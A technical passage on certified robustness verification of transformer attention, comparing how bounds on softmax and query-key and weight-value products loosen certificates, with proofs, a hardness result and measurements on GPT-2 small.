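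Linear bounds can recover part of the dependence when the verifier substitutes them into the planes, because e₁ then appears with opposite signs in the numerator and the reciprocal. But the planes come from the box, which contains the impossible corner. In this example, the complete chain gives an upper bound of 1.76 for the first weight, looser than the 1.5 from intervals.

### Softmax without the extra product

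Dividing the numerator and the denominator by e_j removes the extra product:

a_j = 1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠j} exp(s_l − s_j))

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* that DeepT uses this form and also requires the weights to sum to one, which the method of Shi and colleagues doesn't. In this form, scores appear only in differences, and each weight decreases as any difference s_l − s_j grows. Interval arithmetic on it gives exactly [0.25, 0.75] in the example. But each weight has its own set of exponentials, so a query attending to 32 tokens needs 992 exponentials instead of 32.

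The rewritten form still contains exponentials and a reciprocal, and a verifier that draws separate lines for each loses precision at both. Wei and colleagues instead treat the softmax as one operation. They first construct a curved upper bound that is a concave function of all the scores, and a curved lower bound that is convex. The verifier then uses a tangent plane to each, so it linearises only once. Their tighter upper bound starts from the logarithm of the weight,

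ln a_j = s_j − ln(exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

which is already concave in the scores. A chord bounds the exponential that turns the logarithm back into a weight.

The table gives the extreme values of the resulting bounds on the first weight, with both exponentials in [1, 3]. Wei and colleagues assembled the separate lines in the third row from the two earlier verifiers. The tangent planes touch the curved bounds at the middle of the score box.

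| Treatment of the softmax | Bounds on the weight |
|---|---|
| Intervals for numerator and reciprocal | [0.17, 1.50] |
| Chain of Shi and colleagues | [0.19, 1.76] |
| Rewritten form, separate lines | [0, 1] |
| One operation, tangent planes | [0.20, 0.82] |
| True range | [0.25, 0.75] |

The linear bounds also record how the weight depends on the scores, an advantage that the table does not show. According to Ataei, who used version 0.8.0 of auto_LiRPA, the library now bounds the softmax as one operation by default. Attention then contains only two kinds of product, the query-key product and the weight-value product.

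### One weight, one value

Suppose that a weight a lies in [0.4, 0.6] and a value v in [1, 3]. The intervals have half-widths 0.1 and 1, so the residual product (a − 0.5)(v − 2) is at most 0.1 in absolute value. A single McCormick plane has a worst gap of 0.2 · 2 = 0.4, and the equal mixture of two planes has a worst gap of 0.2. Shi and colleagues choose the upper plane 3a + 0.4v − 1.2. At a = 0.6 and v = 1, this plane gives 1.0 and the product is 0.6, so the gap is 0.4.

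Now let the head attend to two such tokens, with weights a₁ and a₂ and values v₁ and v₂ in the same intervals. The output a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ is an average of two numbers in [1, 3], so it also lies in [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic gives [0.8, 3.6], because it lets both weights be 0.4 or both be 0.6. Adding the planes of Shi and colleagues for the two products gives

(a₁ + a₂) + 0.4(v₁ + v₂) − 0.8 ≤ output ≤ 3(a₁ + a₂) + 0.4(v₁ + v₂) − 2.4

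If the verifier treats the weights as independent, these bounds also range over [0.8, 3.6]. Adding the constraint a₁ + a₂ = 1 tightens this to the exact range, [1, 3], without changing the planes.

A zonotope can build the condition into its symbols, with a₁ = 0.5 + 0.1ε₁ and a₂ = 0.5 − 0.1ε₁. If the values are 2 + ε₂ and 2 + ε₃, the terms in ε₁ cancel and the output is

2 + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.1ε₁ε₂ − 0.1ε₁ε₃

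The last two terms are the residuals, which together lie in [−0.2, 0.2]. The verifier obtains the range [0.8, 3.2]. The cancellation depends on the two values having the same centre. If the centres were 2 and 5, a term −0.3ε₁ would remain, because moving attention between the tokens would change the output.

### Why more tokens need not mean more error

With two tokens, the residuals add up to at most 0.2. This total need not grow with the length of the text, because the weights always sum to one. The total for a score, by contrast, grows with the number of coordinates when their half-widths stay the same.

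Ataei proves a limit on the combined uncertainty of the weights. Let Δ be the width of the widest score interval, and let â_j be the weights when every score is at the middle of its interval. A weight is smallest when its own score is at the lower end and all the others are at their upper ends. Compared with the midpoints, each difference s_l − s_j has then grown by at most Δ, so the weight is at least e^(−Δ)·â_j. By the same reasoning it is at most e^Δ·â_j. The width of its interval is therefore at most (e^Δ − e^(−Δ))·â_j. Since the midpoint weights sum to one, the widths of all the weights together sum to at most

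e^Δ − e^(−Δ) = 2 sinh Δ

A limit on the residuals follows directly. For one output coordinate, the residual of token j is at most the half-width of its weight times the half-width r_j of its value. If r is the largest r_j, the residuals of all tokens together are at most

r · ½ · 2 sinh Δ = r · sinh Δ

The limit on the summed residual doesn't depend on the number of tokens. With score intervals of width 0.2 and values known to within ±1, it is 0.201. The worst gaps of single planes add up to at most four times the limit, and the worst gaps of equal mixtures add up to at most twice the limit. In the two-token example, score intervals of width ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 produce the weight interval [0.4, 0.6]. The limit is then 0.42, about twice the actual summed residual of 0.2.

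For small perturbations, sinh Δ is close to Δ. The score widths and value half-widths both shrink in proportion to the perturbation, so the limit shrinks with its square. But for wide scores, sinh Δ grows exponentially. Ataei perturbed the normalised input tokens to the heads of GPT-2 small and recorded the largest logarithm of the ratio between the two ends of a weight's interval. This logarithm is at most 2Δ, so its median gives a lower bound on the typical Δ. When each token could move by 0.1% of its norm, the median was 0.24, which puts the typical sinh Δ at 0.12 or more. At 2%, the median was 5.24, which puts it at 6.8 or more. The heads attended to between 5 and 13 tokens. Since no weight has a half-width above 0.5, the half-widths could not sum to more than 6.5, so the limit was useless for a typical head.

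Whether the limit holds also depends on how the verifier obtains its weight intervals. Ataei's lemma covers the tight intervals, found by putting one score at one end of its range and the others at the opposite end of theirs. Plain interval arithmetic on the exponentials and their sum gives wider intervals that still satisfy the limit. In the example with exponentials in [1, 3], Δ is ln 3 and 2 sinh Δ is 8/3, which equals the total width of the two intervals from interval arithmetic. The chain of linear bounds can exceed the limit, as its two intervals of [0.19, 1.76] have a total width of 3.14.

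The excess can be much larger with more tokens. For example, 32 tokens may have scores that all lie in [−0.5, 0.5], so that Δ = 1. Every difference s_l − s_j then lies in [−1, 1], and the separate lines for the rewritten softmax bound its exponential from below by 1 + (s_l − s_j). This bound is zero when the difference is −1, so the lower bound on the denominator is 1 and the upper bound on every weight is 1. The lower bound on every weight is 0, so the interval widths sum to 32. The tight interval for each weight is [0.012, 0.081], and the tight widths sum to 2.2, within the lemma's limit of 2.35. The summed residual could therefore be as large as 16r with the loose intervals, compared with 1.1r with the tight ones.

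A verifier that uses planes can avoid this loss with little extra computation by computing the tight intervals separately, using them as one side of the operand box, and keeping its linear bounds for the substitution. In a zonotope, the plain product rule uses the sum of the weight's coefficients as the half-width, so a tighter interval helps only if the rule for the residual also uses it.

### When a score rises as a value falls

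Even tight intervals miss the dependence between a token's weight and its own value. Ataei isolates the effect in an instance with a fixed query and two tokens. The second token is also fixed, with score 0 and value −1. The first depends on a number t in [−ρ, ρ], where ρ is the size of the perturbation. In one member of his family of instances, its score is t/2 and its value is −2t. If a is the weight of the first token, the output is

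−2t·a − (1 − a) = −1 + a(1 − 2t), with a = 1/(1 + exp(−t/2))

As t increases, the token's attention weight rises and its value falls. For ρ up to 1/2, the fall in value outweighs the rise in weight, so the output is largest at t = −ρ, where the value is highest and the weight lowest. A method that uses only the intervals must multiply the highest value by the highest weight, even though the first occurs at t = −ρ and the second at t = ρ. Its bound is therefore too high by (1 + 2ρ)·tanh(ρ/4), which is approximately ρ/4 for small ρ.

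The output moves by about 1.75ρ, so the error is about one seventh of the output's range however small the perturbation becomes. At ρ = 0.1, the true maximum is −0.415 and the bound is −0.385. Ataei considers a second instance in which the score and the value depend on two separate coordinates, each in [−ρ, ρ]. The intervals are the same as before, but the highest value and the highest weight can occur together. Any bound computed from the intervals alone has to be valid for both instances, so it is too high for the first.

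The argument doesn't extend to planes or zonotopes, because they keep the dependence on t. At small ρ, the weight is nearly linear in t, with a ≈ 0.5 + t/8. Suppose the verifier encloses it between the two closest lines with slope 1/8. The planes for the product of a and −2t then give the following errors in the upper bound on the output. U1 is the upper plane that uses the lower end of the weight's range, as in the rule of Shi and colleagues, and U2 is the other upper plane.

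| ρ | Intervals only | U2 | Equal mixture or plain zonotope | U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.00255 | 0.00010 | 0.00005 | 0 |

Reducing the perturbation tenfold reduces the interval error about twelvefold and the errors of U2 and the equal mixture a hundredfold. U1 is exact because it equals the product wherever the weight is at its lower bound, and this output has its maximum there. Treating the residual −t²/4 as a negative multiple of a square would halve the zonotope's error.

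Real verifiers use looser linear bounds on the attention weight, but for a fixed head and a small enough perturbation, the total error still shrinks with the square of the perturbation size. As in affine arithmetic, the error of each smooth operation shrinks at this rate, and substituting one set of bounds into the next only multiplies these errors by bounded coefficients. This argument gives no useful limit on the constant factor, which may grow with the number of tokens and coordinates, and it doesn't cover perturbations near the certified radius, where the intervals may be wide.

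Ataei's measurements agree with this. On the attention heads of GPT-2 small, he found that CROWN's error shrank roughly as the perturbation size to the power 2.1 when the query was fixed and 2.4 when it varied. His conic certificate, which explicitly represents the products of weights and token perturbations, has a proven second-order error.

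## How loose the products are compared with activation functions

For small perturbations, the bounds on a ReLU whose input range straddles zero are looser than those on a single attention product. But bounding a product introduces error whenever both factors vary, and a verifier that bounds products one at a time adds up errors that cannot all occur together.

### One operation on a shrinking interval

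On an input interval [−r, r], the upper line for ReLU is (x + r)/2, which joins the two ends of the graph and lies r/2 above it at zero, so halving r halves the gap. If the input keeps one sign, ReLU is linear and the gap is zero, so the zonotope rule of Singh and colleagues adds a noise symbol only when the input can be both positive and negative. For an interval with centre c and half-width r > |c|, the largest gap of the upper line is (r² − c²)/(2r), which falls to zero as r shrinks to |c|. The relaxation of any ReLU whose input is nonzero at the unperturbed (nominal) point therefore becomes exact when the perturbation is small enough.

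A smooth convex function has no such threshold. The largest gap between the function and the chord above it is about half the second derivative times r², where r is half the interval's width. For the exponential on [−0.1, 0.1], this is 0.005. Halving the interval divides the gap by four but never removes it. The lower line can be the tangent at the centre, where it touches the function.

At the centre of the operand box, every upper plane lies at least rx·ry above the product, and every lower plane lies at least rx·ry below it. The quadratic bounds of Huang and colleagues also have a gap of rx·ry at the centre, though their average gap is two thirds of rx·ry, compared with rx·ry for the best planes.

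The table gives the gap at the centre of the interval, using the chord as the upper bound for the activations and the best planes for the product.

| Operation | Above, r = 1 | Above, r = 0.1 | Above, r = 0.01 | Best possible below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, centred at 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 |
| ReLU, centred at 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential, centred at 0 | 0.54 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 0 |
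| Product, rx = ry = r | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | same as above |

At r = 0.01, the ReLU centred at 0 has a gap 50 times as large as the product's. But most ReLUs in a network are centred further from zero, and they add no looseness once the intervals are narrow enough.

The last column matters when a verifier combines many operations. In an upper bound on a sum, the verifier uses the lower bound of a convex activation with a negative coefficient, which adds no error at the centre, but a product with a coefficient of either sign adds an error there of rx·ry times the coefficient's absolute value.

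### A sum of separate maxima

Ataei proves how much these gaps loosen the overall bound when a verifier bounds each operation separately and adds the results. His result concerns functions without a linear part, such as the remainder left after subtracting a transformer block's linear approximation at the nominal input from the block's response. This remainder and its first derivatives are zero at that input.

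Let λ be the weight with which an operation's output enters the quantity to be bounded. In a network, λ is the derivative of that quantity with respect to the operation's output, as computed by backpropagation. For an activation φ, let κ be the smallest value of λφ″ on the input interval, so that a positive κ means that the weighted activation is convex there. The upper bound from any per-operation relaxation is then at least

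Σ |λ|·rx·ry over all products + Σ ½·max(κ, 0)·r² over all activations

The proof uses values at opposite corners of the operand box. If λ is positive, any plane that lies above λ(x − xc)(y − yc) on the box is at least λ·rx·ry at the corners (xc + rx, yc + ry) and (xc − rx, yc − ry), because the residual product equals rx·ry at both. The plane's value at the centre is the average of its values at these two corners, so it is also at least λ·rx·ry there, although the residual product is zero. If λ is negative, the other two corners give |λ|·rx·ry. For an activation, the ends of the interval replace the corners, and Taylor's theorem shows that the weighted remainder is at least ½κr² at both ends.

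At the nominal input, every factor and every activation input is at the centre of its interval. The separate excesses therefore all occur together at this input, and the combined bound is at least their sum. The true remainder there is zero, and its maximum elsewhere is a joint maximum, because the same perturbation affects all the operations.

Optimising the slopes cannot remove this excess, because the proof holds for every plane above the product. Changing α only tilts the mixture Uα about the centre of the box, where its value is always xc·yc + rx·ry. In a network with several layers, back-substitution multiplies the slopes of successive operations, so the slopes of later operations affect the weights of earlier ones. But if the slopes approach the derivatives at the nominal input as the perturbation shrinks, those weights approach λ, and the leading term of the excess stays the same.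 Optimisation can still reduce higher-order terms, which matter more when the intervals are wide.

The sum (1 + 2t)(1 + t) + (1 − 2t)(1 + t) illustrates the limit. It equals 2 at t = 0, and both products have rx·ry = 2 for t in [−1, 1]. Every termwise upper bound is therefore at least 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, the value that the best mixture, α = 1/4, achieved earlier. The true maximum is 4, because the residuals 2t² and −2t² cancel.

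Once a function has a linear part, slopes can matter a lot. In the earlier example of an attention weight that rises as its value falls, U1 was exact because it has no gap at the input where the output is largest. Optimising α helps by moving the gap away from the inputs that determine the bound, so the larger certified radii from optimised mixtures are compatible with the theorem.

The excess depends on how many directions the operations respond to. Over an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ, the true maximum of a convex quadratic function is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. If the function is a sum of convex activations with constant curvature, the termwise bound is at least ½ρ² times the sum of all the eigenvalues. The bound is therefore at least the true maximum times the effective rank, which is the ratio of that sum to the largest eigenvalue. The effective rank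 is 1 if every operation responds to the same direction, and grows as they respond to more directions equally.

Ataei's simplest example is the variance of a vector's d coordinates, which layer normalisation computes. It contains squares but no products of different quantities. If the vector moves by at most ρ, the second-order part of the variance is at most ρ²/d, but bounding the squares one at a time gives (d − 1)ρ²/d. For GPT-2 small, where d = 768, this termwise bound is 767 times too large. Termwise bounding can thus be as loose for activations as it is for products.

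### A factor of 64 in one attention score

Suppose that an adversary moves a query and a key independently, each within an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ. This can happen when two perturbed tokens attend to each other. Let the projections be identity matrices, so that the query is q̄ + u and the key is k̄ + w, with ‖u‖ ≤ ρ and ‖w‖ ≤ ρ. Leaving out the division by √d_k, which scales everything equally, the score is

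q̄·k̄ + q̄·w + k̄·u + u·w

The residual u·w is at most ρ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and reaches ρ² when u and w are equal vectors of length ρ. A termwise bound uses only the fact that each coordinate of u and w lies in [−ρ, ρ], so it allows ρ² per coordinate and d_k·ρ² in total. With d_k = 64, this is 64 times the true maximum. Reaching the termwise bound would require all 64 coordinates of both vectors to have absolute value ρ, which would give each vector length 8ρ, eight times the adversary's limit.

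How much this matters for the whole score depends on ρ. Let every coordinate of q̄ and k̄ be 1, so the nominal score is 64.

| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum of the score | 65.61 | 81 |
| Best termwise planes | 66.24 | 144 |
| Intervals | 77.44 | 256 |

At ρ = 0.1, the planes overstate the possible rise of the score by 39%. At ρ = 1, they allow a rise of 80 when the true rise is 17. Optimising α doesn't help in this example, even though the score has a linear part, because using the same α for every coordinate gives the bounds in the table whatever its value, and using different values can only loosen them.

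If the adversary instead moves each coordinate independently within [−ρ, ρ] (an ℓ∞ box), all 64 coordinates can reach ρ at the same time. The true maximum of the residual is then 64ρ², and the termwise bound is exact.

DeepT's dual-norm bound is tighter than the termwise bound for the two ℓ2 balls. It first bounds each coordinate of w by ρ, so each query symbol has a coefficient of ρ². The ℓ2 norm of the 64 coefficients is 8ρ², which is too large by a factor of √d_k, compared with d_k for the termwise bound. This calculation gives each ball its own norm constraint, but DeepT's zonotopes have a single constraint for all ℓ2 symbols. Enclosing both balls therefore requires a joint ball of radius √2·ρ, which doubles the bound to 16ρ².

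The identity projections favour DeepT because each coordinate depends on only one symbol. Multiplying both the query and the key by a 64 × 64 Hadamard matrix divided by 8 preserves all lengths and dot products, so the score remains the same function of u and w, but every coordinate now depends on all 64 symbols. The table gives the bounds on the residual in units of ρ², with a separate norm constraint for each ball.

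| Perturbation | Projections | True maximum | Termwise | DeepT fast | DeepT precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 balls | identity | 1 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| ℓ2 balls | Hadamard | 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| ℓ∞ boxes | identity | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| ℓ∞ boxes | Hadamard | 64 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 64 |

With the Hadamard matrix, the fast variant no longer has an advantage for the balls, and the factor of 64 returns for the boxes. Only the precise variant gives the exact maximum for the boxes, because it lets coefficients of opposite sign cancel.

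A trained head's projections are neither of these matrices. For query and key projections W_Q and W_K and tokens in separate ℓ2 balls, the true maximum of the residual is ρ² times the largest singular value of W_Q·W_Kᵀ, the most by which that matrix can stretch a vector. The termwise bound multiplies the length of each column of W_Q by the length of the matching column of W_K, sums these products over the d_k coordinates, and multiplies the sum by ρ². The ratio of this bound to the true maximum can be as low as 1 if all the coordinates respond to the same directions with matching signs, and can exceed 64 if terms with opposite signs nearly cancel. The factor of 64 is therefore an illustration, and the excess for a trained model has to be measured.

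### The test on GPT-2

Ataei measured the looseness on remainders of blocks in GPT-2 small. He perturbed one token at a block's input by at most 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.2% of its length. He then computed the block's remainder and its effect on the queries, keys and values of a head in the next block, weighting these effects by the gradient of the head's output. This gives a single function whose maximum is how far the block's second-order response can move the head's output if the head itself responds linearly. He ran 132 tests, covering four pairs of consecutive blocks, twelve heads and up to three perturbation radii.

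For each test, he compared the upper bound from CROWN with the largest value that repeated local searches found. He also predicted the bound from the sum of separate maxima, using derivatives at the nominal input. He says he stated the predictions before running the computation.

In the 96 tests at the two smaller radii, the largest value found was within 1.5% of the exact second-order maximum, so the remainder was almost purely quadratic. CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum, with a median of 1.63. Part of this gap arises because CROWN's intervals after the attention step are wider than the linear approximation gives. When the formula used CROWN's own operations and intervals, the ratio fell to between 1.11 and 1.54. The prediction also ranked these tests by looseness almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.90 over all 132 tests.

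In the median test, the sum of separate maxima was 140 times the true second-order maximum, and the ratios ranged from 33 to 722. The effective rank accounts for a median factor of 11. A further factor of about 14 arises because the separate bounds leave out cancellation between terms of opposite sign and are computed as if both factors of a product reached their extremes together. These ratios apply only to the second-order remainder, not to CROWN's bound on the whole network, where the linear part can be much larger than the remainder at these radii.

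The breakdown by operation doesn't single out the query-key product. With the softmax counted as one operation, the products of attention weights and values and the operations inside the activation function together contribute 79% to 92% of the predicted sum. The activation function is GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, which GPT-2 approximates using several operations. Ataei doesn't report separate shares for these products and the activation function, so it is unclear from these figures which is larger. The remaining 8% to 21% comes from the query-key products, the softmax and layer normalisation.

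This share is small partly because the adversary perturbs only one token, which usually makes products of two varying factors rarer in the scores than in the weighted sums of values. If the adversary perturbed the whole text, every score would contain such products.

Ataei's experiments on single heads cover that case. He perturbed every token the head read, with the query either held fixed or varying as well. The table shows the median gap of CROWN's bound as a percentage of the range over which the output can move. The optimised version is α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. Each median covers 720 combinations of head and prompt.

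| Perturbation relative to token length | CROWN, query fixed | Optimised, query fixed | CROWN, query varying | Optimised, query varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 18.6% | 15.9% |
| 0.5% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 63.6% | 52.7% |
| 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 217% | 172% |

Letting the query vary makes CROWN's relative gap 9 to 19 times as large. The query-key products probably cause some of this increase, but not all of it, because they are linear when the query is fixed and nonlinear when it varies. A varying query also moves the scores further, and the typical interval for the logarithm of an attention weight becomes about 2.4 times as wide. This would enlarge the errors of the softmax and the weight-value products even if the verifier could bound the scores exactly.

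Slope optimisation reduces the gaps by 15% to 21%. On one prompt, Ataei ran between 20 and 500 optimisation steps at two learning rates, and the median looseness relative to his conic certificate changed by less than 0.1%. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't follow from it, because a head's output has a linear part.

The corner-averaging proof is short enough to check by hand. The measurements deserve more caution because they come from a recent single-author preprint and cover one small model. The block tests also use perturbations of at most 0.2% and don't show how much of the looseness near a certified radius has the same cause.

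### What better softmax bounds gained

Two groups tightened the softmax bounds but kept the same bounding planes for the query-key and weight-value products. Any gain from this measures looseness that better product planes could not have removed directly.

Wei and colleagues used the existing product bounds and left tighter ones to future work. Their baseline also used the rewritten softmax, which contains no product, so their comparison isolates the effect of the bounds on the exponentials and the reciprocal. The table shows the share of test cases each version certified on three image classifiers with attention, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and on a text classifier for SST-2. The last column gives the best result from bounding the softmax as one operation.

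| Model | Largest change per coordinate | Separate lines | One operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 5/256 | 67.8% | 81.2% |
| MNIST, medium | 5/256 | 30.0% | 71.6% |
| MNIST, large | 5/256 | 13.0% | 41.2% |
| SST-2 | 0.10 | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| SST-2 | 0.16 | 26.4% | 28.2% |

On the medium image model, the new softmax bounds more than doubled the share of inputs certified, with the product planes unchanged. One reason is that the separate lines can be very loose. In a test on synthetic scores with intervals of half-width 1, their upper bound on a small attention weight had an average gap at least ten times that of a constant bound. On the text model, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points at any perturbation size. It is unclear from this experiment whether the remaining failures there come from the products, from other operations or from inputs on which the model isn't robust.

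*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect on text models. The method, also called GaLileo, replaces the softmax bounds in the 2020 verifier, CROWN-BaF, with a single linear relaxation in all the scores. It adds no new planes for the query-key or weight-value products, but it removes the extra product inside CROWN-BaF's softmax, so some of its gains come from removing one kind of product.

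According to the abstract, the certified radii are up to 3.24 times as large as CROWN-BaF's, although the largest ratio in the main results table is 2.91. Most ratios are much smaller. On SST, they range from 1.00 to 1.09 for three layers and from 1.16 to 1.38 for six or twelve. On Yelp, they range from 1.13 to 1.33 for three layers and from 1.45 to 2.91 for six. The running times hardly differ.

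The printed formulas for the new relaxation are not always sound, so these radii need a caveat. In one counterexample, there are two tokens, with the first score in [0, 1] and the second in [−1, 0]. The first token's weight is smallest when both scores are 0, where it is 0.5. Moving either score alone to the other end of its range raises the weight to 0.731, so the formula gives the lower plane a slope of 0.231 in each direction. When both scores move, the plane reaches 0.962, which is above the true weight of 0.881, so the plane is not a lower bound. The formula takes the slope along each edge of the box with the other scores fixed, but this slope can shrink when they move. The published proof of the general theorem contains the same mistake.

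The program may differ from the printed formulas, and the example doesn't show that any particular radius is wrong. Still, GaLileo's ratios are weaker evidence about the softmax than the results of Wei and colleagues, whose bounds follow from tangents to convex and concave functions.

Zhang and colleagues also combined their softmax relaxation with zonotopes and compared it with DeepT on Yelp. The ratio of the radii was about 1.1 for three layers, between 0.82 and 1.02 for six, and between 2.33 and 3.11 for twelve. They attribute the mixed results to the fact that zonotopes require parallel upper and lower bounds, which their relaxation wasn't designed for.

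The same experiments also allow a comparison of CROWN-BaF and DeepT that doesn't depend on the new formulas. For six-layer Yelp models with a hidden size of 128, the average ℓ2 radius was 0.0056 with CROWN-BaF and 0.088 with DeepT, about 16 times as large. For three layers, the radii were 0.137 and 0.194, a ratio of only 1.4. The two methods may not have run on the same sentences, so the ratios are approximate. Even so, the six-layer ratio is much larger than the gain of at most 2.91 from the new softmax relaxation within CROWN-BaF. This suggests that in deeper models, how a verifier carries dependence and errors from one operation to the next can matter more than how tightly it bounds any single operation.

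## Methods that go beyond one plane per product

Splitting the problem into cases, or bounding all the products of an attention head jointly, gives tighter bounds than treating each product separately, but takes more computation. Complexity theory limits how tight the bounds from any efficient method can be.

### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

Ataei proves that certifying a head is NP-hard when a query and a key vary in boxes. The proof encodes maximum cut, a well-known hard problem, in one attention score. Maximum cut is the problem of dividing a graph's points into two groups so that as many of its lines as possible run between the groups.

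The construction has two tokens. The second token supplies the query u and always has score 0 and value 0. The first supplies the key u′ and always has value 1. All coordinates of u and u′ vary independently in [−1, 1]. For any nonzero integer matrix Q, suitable attention weights make the first token's score

s = uᵀQu′ / T, where T is the sum of the absolute values of Q's entries

The output is the first token's attention weight, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This weight rises with s, so maximizing the output also maximizes uᵀQu′.

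The encoding of a graph gives u′ one coordinate per point and Q two rows per line. For a line between points i and j, the two rows compute u′_i − u′_j and u′_j − u′_i. Since uᵀQu′ is linear in each coordinate, it reaches its maximum where every coordinate is −1 or 1. The signs of u′ then divide the points into two groups. With the best signs for u, a line between the groups contributes 2 from each row, and a line inside a group contributes nothing. The maximum is therefore four times the size of the largest cut. In a triangle, at most two of the three lines can run between the groups, so the maximum is 8. Since T = 12, the highest score is 8/12 and the largest output is 0.661.

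The values in this construction are constant, so the difficulty comes only from the query-key products. If the scores could instead vary independently over intervals, sorting the tokens by value would be enough to find the worst case.

Ataei also shows that good approximations can be hard to compute. He rescales the construction so that the score ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can then bound the output of every such head to within 1/200 of the output's range. Because 1/200 is small, the theorem doesn't rule out a fast method with an error of, say, 5% on every head. It also doesn't show that the heads of trained models are hard to bound this closely.

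Both results are for boxes. If two tokens instead vary in Euclidean balls centred at zero and the values are fixed, the highest score is the product of the two radii and the largest singular value of a matrix, which is easy to compute. The complexity for balls is still open when there are more tokens or the values vary.

### The exception of a fixed query

When the query is fixed, each score depends on one token only. Let v_j be the value of token j along the direction of interest. The output is

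Σ e^(s_j) v_j / Σ e^(s_j)

and it is at most λ exactly when Σ e^(s_j)(v_j − λ) ≤ 0. Each term of this sum depends on a different token, so a verifier can maximise the terms separately and add the maxima without losing anything. The total falls as λ rises, and the λ at which it reaches zero is the exact worst case. Repeated halving of an interval for λ finds it to any accuracy.

Each maximisation is two-dimensional. As a token ranges over a box, the pair (s_j, v_j) ranges over a polygon with at most twice as many corners as the token has varying coordinates. The term reaches its maximum on the polygon's boundary.

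In the earlier example, one token has score 0 and value −1, and the other has score t/2 and value −2t, with t in [−0.1, 0.1]. The test for λ = −0.4 adds the fixed token's term, −0.6, to the maximum of e^(t/2)(0.4 − 2t), which is 0.571 at t = −0.1. The total is −0.029, so the output never reaches −0.4. For λ = −0.43, the total is +0.029, so some input produces an output above −0.43. The exact maximum, −0.415, lies between these values. This method considers each token's score and value together, so the dependence between them causes no error. The argument fails if the query varies, because every score depends on the query and different terms may reach their maxima at different queries.

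When the query can take only a few values, the verifier can solve one fixed-query problem for each. In the earlier attack on 20 words with two synonyms each, a first-layer token depends on only one word, so three such problems give a head's exact worst case over all 3²⁰ sentences. Ataei solved 17,280 fixed-query problems on GPT-2 small, with continuous perturbations, in a median of 0.13 seconds each.

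### Splitting an interval

A verifier can cut the interval of x in half and bound the product separately on each half. This halves the width Δx, and so also halves the worst gap of a single plane, which is ΔxΔy. In the running example, cutting x in [−1, 3] at 1 reduces the worst gap from 8 to 4. The verifier must prove the property on both halves to prove it on the original box.

When the factors depend on the input, the cut also restricts the input. Let x = 1 + 2t and y = 1 + t with t in [−1, 1]. The true minimum of xy is −0.125, and the best mixture of the lower planes gives a lower bound of −1. The half with x ≤ 1 is where t ≤ 0. On this half, the lower planes become −1 − t and 1 + 5t, and their best mixture gives −2/3. If the verifier also used t ≤ 0 to shrink y's interval to [0, 1], the bound would improve to −1/2. On the other half, the product is at least 1.

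Cutting the interval of one factor in each of the 64 products in a score would produce 2⁶⁴ cases, one for each combination of halves. Branch-and-bound avoids most of them by splitting only the cases it has not yet proved. GenBaB, the method of Shi, Jin and colleagues, extends this approach to products and other nonlinear operations. It starts from one case and repeatedly takes an unproved case, cuts the interval of one quantity, and computes new bounds for the two halves. The run succeeds when no unproved case remains, and fails if time runs out first.

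GenBaB cuts the intervals of quantities instead of splitting operations. If 32 queries multiply the same key coordinate, one cut to that coordinate's interval narrows the operand boxes of all 32 products. GenBaB uses Lagrange multipliers to add the resulting restriction, such as x ≤ 1, to the bound propagation. To save time, it updates only the interval that it cuts, so y would keep the interval [0, 2] in the example.

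GenBaB cuts at the point that minimises the total volume between the lower and upper bounds over the two halves. For one product, this volume is proportional to the square of each width. If the cut divides Δx into a and b, the total is proportional to a² + b², which is smallest when a = b, so the best cut for a product on its own is at the midpoint. Other points can be better for curved functions such as sine, or when the same quantity is an input to several operations. GenBaB computes the best points once per model and stores them in a table, which took 746 seconds for the vision transformers in the experiments.

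Choosing which quantity to cut is harder because testing every candidate with a full propagation would take too long. During the initial pass, GenBaB stores linear bounds on each candidate in terms of the network input. To score a candidate, it recomputes the bounds only for the operations that directly follow the cut. It then substitutes the stored bounds, instead of propagating all the way back to the input, to estimate the final bound.

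The table gives the results on the 300 hard vision-transformer cases from the earlier test of optimised bounds, with each pixel value changed by at most 1/255 and a time limit of 300 seconds.

| Layers, heads | Cases | DeepT | No splitting | ReLU splits only | All splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
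| Total | 300 | 2 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

Splitting raises the number of proofs from 22 to 242, but cuts on the ReLUs alone account for 235 of these. Allowing cuts on products, exponentials, divisions, squares and square roots adds only seven. One likely reason is that a single cut at zero removes a ReLU's gap completely, while a product keeps half of its gap after a cut. On three recurrent networks that contain products but no ReLUs, splitting increased the total only from 107 proofs to 118. These results strongly support branch-and-bound for networks with ReLUs but give little evidence that splitting the attention products helps.

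### Exact solvers

A linear program with all four McCormick planes for every product only bounds the exact answer. A general-purpose solver can find that answer, to within a tolerance, by also splitting the boxes until its upper and lower bounds agree. The softmax complicates this approach because its exponentials must also be approximated.

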